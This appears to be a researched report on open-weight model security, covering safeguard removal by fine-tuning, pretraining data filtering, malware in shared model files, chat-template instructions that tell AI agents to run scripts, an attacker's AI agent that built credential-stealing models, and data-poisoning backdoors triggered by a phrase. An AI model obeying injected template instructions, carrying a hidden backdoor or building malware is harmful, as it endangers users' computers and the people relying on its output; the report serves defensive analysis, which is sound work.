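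On CIFAR-10 the same attack gives a different result:

| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand-in undefended** | 85.55% | 15.68% |
| **Stand-in defended** | 29.82% | 29.47% |

Here a defended target does better than an undefended one, whichever stand-in model the attacker uses. The attacker can infer from this that the target will be defended, so disclosing that choice doesn't help them.

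Disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose among all nine attacks, disclosure made the defender no worse off on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues present this as evidence that transparency can harm security. It can, but the measured harm is tiny compared with the benefit of having a defence, because a sensible attacker would usually guess that the target is defended anyway.

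The defender's loss from disclosure also depends on the game's requirement that the defender announce one definite choice. If the defender instead announced that it uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time, but kept secret which model was running, both stand-ins would still give the attacker 36.07%, so the announcement would not help the attacker. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, since the defender can publish the policy as long as the individual choice stays secret.

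The payoffs cover only attacked images. In practice, a defender would also care about unaltered images, and undefended models classify more of those correctly.

### From image classifiers to language models

Fenaux and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but their finding that a similar stand-in helps the attacker probably carries over to other kinds of model. Tan and colleagues found that attacks usually transferred best when the attacker had the right original, and Angell and colleagues found that internal similarity predicts transfer between language models.

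The size of the effect probably doesn't apply to language models. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories, so an attacker can easily define a wrong answer and optimise an input towards it. Jia and colleagues point out that a language model writes an open-ended reply, and the attacker's goal often concerns its meaning. Commercial language models also combine several defences, including filters outside the model, so they can't be classed simply as defended or undefended. The results for image inputs to language models are closer to Fenaux's setting, but Jia and colleagues did not compare defended with undefended stand-ins.

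To repeat the calculation for language models, researchers would need success rates for all four combinations of stand-in and target. If safety training made attacks less successful whichever stand-in the attacker used, announcing that a model had it would not harm the defender in this game, as was the case on CIFAR-10. Revealing how a defence works could do more harm. Zingg and colleagues cite some evidence that attackers succeed more often when they have access to a model's guardrails, which gives the hospital a reason to say that its triage service has a filter without publishing the filter.

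## Changing a released model to remove its safeguards

Someone who has a model's weights can change them as well as read them. Suppose the hospital has trained its triage model to refuse questions about lethal doses. Jailbreaking the model requires finding wording that gets past the refusal, and the same wording may fail on the next question. A person with the weights can instead tamper with the model by changing them in a way the hospital did not intend, and the resulting version may answer almost anything. Fine-tuning is the best-studied method of tampering. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that deleting parts of a model, merging it with another or compressing it can also weaken its safeguards.

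An altered model that is honestly labelled as no longer refusing requests puts third parties at risk, such as someone whom one of its users wants to poison. The people who download it get what they expected, and it does nothing to their computers. Malware hidden in a model file, by contrast, harms the person who loads it.

### Why safeguards come off easily

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. The developer then trains it, in a much shorter stage, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

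The later training usually leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around a model's underlying capabilities. The triage model may refuse to state a lethal dose, but it still contains the figures it learned from pharmacology textbooks. A person who fine-tunes it only has to suppress the refusals, which takes far less training than teaching it pharmacology.

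*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes 2024 work by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Models became much more willing to answer when that part was removed.

The hospital could also add a filter that blocks dangerous replies, but the filter is a separate program, so anyone running their own copy of the model can leave it out. Casper and colleagues still think releasing filters with open models is valuable, because an honest clinic would want to use one.

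The staged release of GLM-5.3 shows how little a developer can do to protect a released model's safeguards. It included a two-week delay to test and strengthen them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic then tested the model, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells competing models.

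Removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable, so the danger depends on what the model could already do. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of Anthropic's attempts. A much weaker model would be of little use to an attacker, even with its refusals removed.

### How long tamper-resistant training lasts

Some developers try to remove the dangerous knowledge itself after pretraining, or to train the model so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore it. Results have been poor. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed such "unlearning".

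Casper and colleagues give a somewhat higher figure, reporting that the best methods last for several hundred steps of fine-tuning. In each step, the training software processes a small batch of examples and then adjusts the weights. Batches vary in size, and the software can reuse an example many times, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine the number of examples.

The figure of several hundred examples comes from independent tests. People who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands. One likely reason for the gap is that developers have trained their models against only a narrow range of attacks, and a defence that withstands one kind of fine-tuning can fail when somebody changes the settings or the data. Defences that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

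Making a safeguard take ten times as much fine-tuning to remove might not stop many attackers. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands, at little extra cost. One team can also share its altered model with everyone else, so the amount of fine-tuning needed to remove a safeguard is a poor guide to how many people it will stop.

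Developers rarely publish tests of how their open models behave after tampering. As of their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such tests before release. Without these tests, a developer may know that its model refuses dangerous requests but not what the model can do once someone removes the refusals.

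### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model can't reveal facts it never learned, so a developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They aimed to keep the models from gaining knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with exam questions on relevant but fairly harmless biology.

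Their filter had two parts. A program first searched every pretraining document for 6,178 technical terms and accepted the documents that contained fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. A small language model could then read the remaining documents and accept the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second part and discarded every document the program had flagged.

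Filtering added little to the cost. The researchers estimated the computation for one training run by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens and by about 8.32 operations for each combination:

8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.50 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations

Building the two-part filter and applying it to all the data took another 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of that total.

The strictly filtered model scored 35% on multiple-choice questions about the target topics, compared with 43% for an unfiltered model. On a harder version, in which the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, the scores were 24% and 36%. Guessing would give about 25%. The filtered model averaged only about half a percentage point lower than the unfiltered one on four tests of general ability.

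The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about the target topics. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the best post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the post-training defences. A clinic that adapts a model for its own use could therefore weaken such a defence by accident.

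These models were far less capable than leading ones. The unfiltered version answered only 43% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so filtering had limited knowledge to remove. The tests also measured a proxy for dangerous knowledge, not whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. The attacker's 305 million tokens were only about 0.06% of the training text, so the attacker needed very little computing compared with the developer.

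### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard O'Brien and colleagues built would cost less than $100. The four fine-tuning runs in the original experiment took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so renting the processors for one full run would cost about $50.

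That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think that data, more than computing power, could become the main obstacle. The papers and exam questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to assemble, and data on a dangerous procedure might require rarer expertise. However, an attacker only has to assemble the data once and can then share it, and nobody has measured how good the data needs to be.

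Maiwald and colleagues ran their own test on protein models, which learn patterns in the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that excluded proteins from viruses. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their performance on others. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins, performance recovered almost completely. For the largest model, the computing time cost between $47 and $79.

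Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to make filtering stronger by removing individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

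These large factors measure how much filtering impairs a model before anyone tampers with it, not how hard the damage is to repair. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured repair directly, again with medicine as the stand-in. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be fine-tuned on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

They also tested a new method that uses some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the software takes one step in the opposite direction on medical text, making the model worse at predicting it. The table shows how many million fine-tuning tokens it takes to undo each method.

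| Method | 113 million weights | 521 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing words and phrases | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Removing documents and suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression during pretraining made recovery about 20 times slower than removing documents alone did. Removing words and phrases, which had looked powerful in Rathi and Radford's comparison, only about doubled the number of tokens needed for recovery. Even the best result is small in absolute terms: the largest model was pretrained on roughly 21 billion tokens, and an attacker could undo the suppression with about 0.01% as many.

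Document filtering failed after about 100,000 tokens in this experiment but lasted through hundreds of millions in the one by O'Brien and colleagues. The two experiments measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. A model can learn to predict the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns enough facts to pass an exam. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well past the point of recovery on medical papers, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than models with filtering alone.

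The advantage of suppression grew with model size in these tests, and so did the cost of recovery in the protein models. If both trends continued, larger models would be harder to repair. But the largest model in either experiment had 3 billion weights, far fewer than leading open models, and repairing it still cost less than $80.

### What filtering can't withhold

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models passages containing the answers to exam questions, and the filtered models answered the questions well. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material, stopped the models from using the passages. But none of the defences held up when the models were both fine-tuned and given the passages.

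This weakness might matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. Experts search for technical information better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model without knowledge of a subject can research it as well as a model with that knowledge.

Filtering also works poorly on behaviour that requires no specialised knowledge. Models trained without toxic text can still learn to insult people, and removing that text has sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents but can pick up general tendencies from many kinds of text. If they are right, filtering might prevent a model from learning a laboratory technique but could not stop someone from training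 it to harass patients.

Filtering is most difficult when the same knowledge is both useful and dangerous. The triage model needs information about lethal doses so that it can tell a parent whose child has swallowed tablets to go to hospital immediately. Similarly, a model needs information about how cyberattacks work to help prevent them. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities that are so closely tied to useful ones.

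As a compromise, a developer could confine the knowledge to a small set of weights during training and delete those weights from the public version. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developer could then keep the complete model for trusted users. The hospital could use the complete version on its own service, but clinics that downloaded the reduced version would have a worse triage model.

Filtering can also fail because of how a developer does it. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. Developers seldom say how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't easily tell why filtering works for one model and not another.

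### Altered models in circulation

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the site hosted more than two million public models by 2025, so the tagged models were probably no more than about 0.3% of the total.

The number of tagged models is an imperfect measure of the problem. Several may be versions of the same original, and a tag doesn't prove that the change worked. In one uploader's own tests, an altered version of GLM-5.3 still refused 7.5% of harmful requests. The count also leaves out altered models that are untagged or shared elsewhere, and it doesn't show how many people use these models or what they use them for.

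The evidence of harm is clearer for images. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Some people who want a model without safeguards intend no harm. Security staff, for example, may need one to write a test attack on their own systems. Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen describe Anthropic's Mythos as a version of its Fable model without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

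Mythos and the altered models on Hugging Face differ mainly in who can get them. Anthropic can choose who uses Mythos, but someone who uploads an altered model usually can't control who downloads it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from distributing the results to everyone. In October, Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left others available, so its policy on such models is unclear. The marginal risk from hosting any one altered model may be small, since a criminal who can't get it may easily find another.

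### The same weakness in closed models

Several companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without receiving its weights. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private version and runs it on its own servers. Gomes argues that this service has the same weakness as an open release. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The same kind of attack worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model. Gomes concludes that restricting open models addresses only one way to remove safeguards and leaves the underlying vulnerability in place.

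The experiment shows that keeping weights secret doesn't protect a model's refusals if customers can retrain it. But it involved an old model, and the provider of a closed model still has other defences after the refusals fail. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes that Anthropic screens requests to its closed models and can shut down accounts, neither of which is possible with a downloaded copy. A company that offers fine-tuning can also inspect the customer's examples, keep its filters running on the altered model and delete it if it finds misuse. The customer never receives the altered weights, so they can't upload them to a hub.

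These controls work only if the company uses them and notices the misuse. Casper and colleagues describe detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem. Even harmless-looking data can have unwanted effects, as the fine-tuning experiments with copyrighted books showed. Closing an account also can't take back answers the customer has already received. Gomes is right that a closed model isn't automatically safe, but an attack through a fine-tuning service is easier to contain than one on a downloaded copy.

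A fine-tuning service could also help a developer prepare for an open release. Casper and colleagues suggest offering one first, to see how people alter the model while the developer still controls every copy. Such a service would usually not restrict the training data, because the developer would want to see what kinds of misuse publication would make possible. If the hospital found customers training its triage model to give lethal doses, it could keep the weights private.

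## Malware carried inside shared model files

An altered triage model may give a clinic's patients dangerous answers. A downloaded model file that contains malware can also take over the computer that loads it and expose any passwords and patient records that computer can reach. This can happen even if the model answers badly or doesn't work at all.

### Why loading a model can run code

Weights are only numbers, so a computer also needs instructions for using them, such as what each layer of the model calculates. The loading software already contains these instructions for common designs, but often not for new ones. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, explain that developers then have to ship their own code with the weights. Some file formats save a whole model as a series of steps for rebuilding it in memory. In either case, the computer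 follows instructions that a stranger wrote, with the same permissions as the person who loaded the model. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, quote Google's security team: "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

Many machine-learning tools save models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects in a file. A pickle file is in effect a small program for rebuilding those objects, and it can call functions elsewhere on the computer. A normal model file uses those functions to create tables of weights, but a malicious one can use them to start any program the user could start. The calls run while the file loads, before anyone has given the model an input.

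Custom loading code is ordinary Python in files beside the weights. The widely used transformers library runs it automatically as the model loads, but only if the user has turned on a setting called `trust_remote_code`.

A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the exact text a language model reads. GGUF, a format often used to run language models on personal computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes that anyone can change the template with standard file-editing tools, without retraining the model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) says that many programs that run GGUF models give the template no access to the operating system. But a template can still add hidden instructions to the conversation. These might tell the model to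 recommend a harmful command, or tell an AI agent to run one.

An attacker can also hide a program after the weights in a GGUF file. The start of the file records where the weights begin and end, and loading software ignores anything beyond them. The program does nothing until something else extracts and starts it.

| Where the harmful material is | What must happen before it does damage | Does the safetensors format prevent it? |
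|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Someone loads the file without restrictions | Yes |
| Custom loading code | Someone loads the model with custom code allowed | No |
| Chat template | A person or an agent acts on the added instructions, or the template breaks out of weak restrictions | No |
| Data after the weights | Something extracts the hidden program and starts it | Yes |

### What safetensors prevents

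Safetensors, first released in September 2022, stores weights as plain data, with no code for the computer to execute. Düzgün says the format's loading software rejects a file unless the declared weights fill it exactly, which leaves no room for a program at the end.

These protections cover only the weights file. If the hospital's triage model had an unusual design, clinics would still need its custom code. Models in safetensors format also have chat templates, which are in a separate file. A clinic that checks only the format of the weights could therefore still run malicious code from another file in the download. An attacker could also hide a program inside the weights by slightly changing many of the numbers, as researchers demonstrated in 2021, though separate code would have to extract it. No file format can reveal harmful behaviour that the model learned in training.

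Many publishers were slow to adopt safetensors. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 22,834 model files on Hugging Face and found that 41% used safetensors and 59% used formats it classed as unsafe. The unsafe class included ONNX, a format that limits a model to predefined operations and that scikit-learn's documentation calls the "most secure solution" for saving its models. The share of files that could easily run code was therefore lower than 59%, and it may have fallen since.

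Developers report errors and compatibility problems when converting old models, and worry that the converted models will behave differently, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025). A clinic that converts the triage model should test it again. If the clinic doesn't trust the original pickle file, it should convert the file on an isolated computer, because the conversion software may have to load the file first.

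### Custom code on five platforms

Siddiq and colleagues measured how many shared models come with custom loading code. They searched five platforms for model repositories with a tag or file name that indicates such code. For OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library, they included every repository.

| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
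| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The low share on Hugging Face still amounts to tens of thousands of repositories. One of them hosts the well-known DeepSeek-R1, so users of popular models may encounter custom code more than 1.74% of the time. Some repositories may also be counted on more than one platform, because OpenCSG lets users copy repositories from other sites in bulk.

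The researchers then identified the Python files that could run while a model loads, about half of the 128,487 they had collected, and checked those files with three tools that look for insecure code. On Hugging Face, the tools flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the repositories with custom code. Many of the warnings were minor. In one tool's results, 78% were for using a Python check that is typically low-risk.

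A fourth tool compared the code with thousands of known malware signatures and flagged 7% of these repositories, but 83% of its matches were for a 3D graphics format. Siddiq and colleagues say most matches identify file types and checks of the computer's environment, not confirmed malware. Their results show how many models could run a stranger's code without establishing how many would do harm.

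As of October 2025, none of the five platforms fully isolated custom code from the rest of the user's computer. Hugging Face was the only one with documented automatic malware scanning. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution instead, which is practical for 16 repositories but not for two million.

Siddiq and colleagues also read just over 600 online discussions about the settings that allow custom code. Some developers thought `trust_remote_code` only let the software read descriptive information about a model, and others confused it with choosing a version of the model. These discussions show that such mistakes happen, but they can't be used to estimate how common the mistakes are, because people often post when something has gone wrong.

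### Loading tools that promise safety

Some tools save a complete model, including its design, but check the file before rebuilding anything from it. Digregorio and colleagues examined two of them, the "safe mode" of Keras (a library for building neural networks) and Skops (a format that Hugging Face introduced for scikit-learn models). Both describe the model in JSON, a text data format, instead of using pickle.

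The researchers found six previously unknown flaws by studying the tools' source code. Each let an attacker run code of their choice through a specially made model file. In four cases, the JSON held no code but could name functions on the user's computer, which the loading software ran without adequate checks. In the other two, the software accepted an older kind of file and skipped its usual protections without warning.

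The developers fixed all six flaws, but many users keep using old versions of the software. After Keras released the first fix, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones.

With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded a working attack for each flaw several weeks after the flaws had become public. Hugging Face labelled three of the six files "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth never received a final label because one scanner stalled. The two "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. Harmless Keras models that contained a layer with custom code were also labelled "Unsafe". Six files are too few to estimate how often the scanners fail, but the test showed that Hugging Face could label a file "Safe" when no scanner had been able to analyse it.

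Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed users to find out how such labels affect them. They didn't tell participants that the study was about security. They analysed answers from the 53 of 62 respondents who had loaded or shared models. Each participant saw short programs that loaded a model with a protective setting on or off, and rated how comfortable they would feel running them.

| Setting | Average comfort out of 10, off | Average comfort, on | Worried that the model could run code, off | Worried, on |
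|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras "safe mode" | 4.5 | 7.8 | 83% | 15.1% |
| PyTorch "weights only" | 5.9 | 7.0 | 52.8% | 24.5% |

Both settings block common attacks, so the participants had reason to feel safer. But safe mode had serious flaws, and with safe mode on, few participants still considered that a model might run code. A setting's name may influence people as much as what it does. With the protection off, a malicious file can run any code in either tool, yet far more participants worried about Keras, where the program they saw set "safe mode" to "false".

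Similarly, 39 of the 53 participants said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub that scans its files. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited participants through social media and direct contact, so the proportions may not hold for developers in general.

### Malware in GGUF files

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün's report on the scan describes five malicious GGUF models, uploaded from two accounts and downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that all five were advertised as "uncensored". People who want a model without safeguards often have to get it from an uploader they know nothing about, which makes them easy targets.

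One account had uploaded two models, each with a Windows program hidden after the weights. The program would give an attacker remote control of the computer and steal passwords. The chat templates were clean until 26 November, when the account replaced them with ones that made the model begin every answer with a command for the user to run. That command would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. The other account's three models contained no hidden program, but their templates included instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

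Düzgün writes that researchers had already demonstrated both techniques separately, but that no one had publicly reported an attack combining them. Neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners flagged the files.

The report's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but that figure comes from 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that one person can account for several. Loading any of the five models did no damage by itself. The first account's models could infect only Windows users who ran the command that the model printed. Anyone who downloaded them before 26 November received the hidden program without the template that would start it. The other three models could do harm only if the user had let an AI agent run commands.

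The number of infected computers is unknown and could be far below 2,428. A fake OpenAI release logged 244,000 downloads in May 2026, according to CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026), but it too may have infected far fewer computers, because its malware worked only on Windows.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but downloads had reached 2,807 by 28 November. A copy of one model was still available from Ollama, another site that distributes models.

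### An AI agent that stole its own keys

Two days before the Malspark scan, the security company JFrog published a report called *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. It describes an AI agent that built malicious models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. The agent was part of ARTEX, the tool that Microsoft had seen attackers use to search GitHub for keys.

According to the summary of JFrog's findings in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the AI agent's first upload looked like a version of a Llama model but contained a program that steals credentials. The agent put the program in custom loading code and pickle files, and also tried to use the chat template to reach the operating system. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The program worked as intended and sent the data it found to Hugging Face,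 where JFrog could read it. The data included the agent's own key for an AI service, a database password and its list of tasks.

The leak revealed what the operator was doing, including running a phishing server, but JFrog could not identify the person. Five hours after the first upload, the same account published a model that contained only code and no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. A scanner that looks for dangerous pickle files would find none in such a model.

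Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The mistake that exposed this operation was easy to avoid, so other operators may not repeat it. An agent that can build, upload and test a new version within hours also makes it easy for attackers to replace models that a hub removes.

### How many shared models are malicious

Earlier reports gave much higher numbers than Malspark's five. In 2024, JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face that did something hidden and unwanted when loaded. But most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, and JFrog called only 10 "truly malicious", according to Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. Another scanner, MalHug, identified 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 by looking for suspicious code without running it.

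Much larger totals count scanner warnings rather than confirmed malware. Digregorio and colleagues cite Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, which had flagged 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. The researchers' own test showed how a harmless model can receive such a warning.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, used a stricter definition. Their system, ModelShield, loads and runs each model and flags it only if it carries out an observable harmful action. Among 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms between March and May 2026, it flagged 41, all on Hugging Face. Ali and Case describe two of these as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the computer and had 108 downloads in the three days before they detected it. The other collected information about the computer and sent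 it out. Some of the other 39 may be demonstrations, as were most of the models JFrog found in 2024.

| Scan | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| JFrog, 2024 | Models that did something hidden and unwanted when loaded | About 100, of which 10 "truly malicious" |
| MalHug | Models with code that looked malicious | 91 of more than 705,000 |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | Models with at least one "unsafe or suspicious" issue | 51,700 |
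| Ali and Case, spring 2026 | New uploads that carried out a harmful action | 41 of 145,000, including two cases of real-world malware |
| Malspark, November 2026 | GGUF models with malicious templates, two of which also had hidden programs | 5 |

Each scan looked for something different, so these numbers can't show whether malicious models are becoming more or less common. Malspark's count of five is also not the total for Hugging Face, because the scan's published findings concern GGUF models and provide little evidence about malicious pickle files or loading code. The scan also covered only what was online on one day, after Hugging Face had removed the models that JFrog reported.

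The stricter counts suggest that real malware is rare. Ali and Case found two cases among about 105,000 new Hugging Face uploads. Malspark found five among the 226,310 GGUF repositories that Faisal reports, or about one in 45,000. A clinic's risk depends much more on which models it chooses than on the overall rate. An "uncensored" model from an unknown account is riskier than a random download, and the hospital's official release should be safer.

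### Choosing a defence

Safe formats and restricted loading are the easiest protections against malicious pickle files. PyTorch has loaded only weights and simple data from pickle files by default since version 2.6. This default would have blocked the pickle files in JFrog's case, but not the same program in the custom loading code.

Refusing to run custom code blocks that route, and most models on Hugging Face don't need it. A clinic that does need it can read the code and then pin the exact version it reviewed, so that the uploader can't later change the files it runs. Pinning would also have protected people who downloaded Malspark's first two models while their templates were clean, but it doesn't help if the chosen version is already malicious. The hospital can make refusal easier by choosing a design that standard software supports and publishing the triage model without custom code.

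To guard against harmful chat templates, ThreatRoundup advises organisations to supply a template they have reviewed instead of using the one in the file. Software that runs models should also restrict what templates can do, as the transformers library does. Some model servers don't, and on those servers the template in JFrog's case could have reached the operating system.

Isolation limits the damage when the other defences fail. The clinic could load an unfamiliar model on a machine that holds no passwords or patient records and can't connect to the internet. Keeping credentials off that machine matters because an attacker could use them to break into others. According to the security company Elastic, a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines in July 2026, and the AI agent behind the attack then collected credentials and used them to reach other systems.

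A partial network block can fail to stop data theft. The malware JFrog found sent stolen data to Hugging Face, so a firewall that allowed all traffic to the site would not have stopped it. ThreatRoundup recommends letting isolated machines download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. Isolation also fails if a person carries the attack outside, for example by copying a command the model prints and running it on their own computer.

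Scanning can catch malicious models before anyone loads them, but results vary widely between scanners. Most scanners read a file without running it and check its contents against lists of allowed or forbidden functions. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that such lists are inherently incomplete. Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found, four scanners of this kind detected 29%, 56%, 80% and 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield because it excludes any malicious models that ModelShield missed. PickleBall, which uses a stricter list, blocked every malicious file in its tests but also refused to load 20% of the harmless ones.

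Running a model and watching what it does can reveal attacks that aren't on any list. ModelShield detected all 29 published variants of attacks designed to evade scanners, and none of the other scanners did. Half of its scans took 12.3 seconds or less, so a hub could plausibly use it to check new uploads.

Attacks are hard to distinguish from normal loading, which also opens files and starts processes. Ali and Case report that 84% of the models flagged by an earlier system of this type were false alarms. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) address this by defining what a model should do while loading, answering and training, and treating anything else as suspicious. They observed no false alarms or missed attacks in their tests, which included 77,974 files from Hugging Face, but with that many real files it is hard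 to be sure that no attack went unnoticed.

A test run can't detect malware that stays inactive during the test. ModelShield would probably have passed the GGUF models that Malspark found, because loading them and printing text are not harmful actions. Malspark's free scanner checks for suspicious templates and data after the weights without running anything, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. A hub therefore needs both kinds of scanner, and should label each file with the checks it ran.

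## Hidden behaviour that inspection may not reveal

Suppose the hospital pays a contractor to maintain its booking program, and the contractor writes much of the code with an open-weight model from a hub. The weights are in safetensors format, with a standard chat template and no custom loading code, so the download passes every malware check. The model writes sound code for the contractor's other customers, but when a project mentions the hospital's name, it leaves out the check that stops one patient from opening another's appointments.

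This model has a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, in this case the hospital's name. Unlike malware in a model file, a backdoor in the weights is learned by the model, and it harms people who rely on the model's answers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) draws the same distinction and likens a backdoor to a conditional instruction such as "if you see this phrase, do that".

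The contractor could test the model on thousands of programming tasks without mentioning the hospital. Even if one task did mention it, the missing check would look like an ordinary programming mistake.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

Anyone who fine-tunes a model can plant a backdoor by training it on examples that pair a trigger with bad behaviour. An outsider can also try data poisoning, which means posting such examples where developers collect training text. Earlier research assumed that the outsider had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount for a large model.

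Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. This was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

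They measured success by the increase in perplexity, or how unpredictable the model's text was. An increase of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough for the attack to succeed. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. That model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

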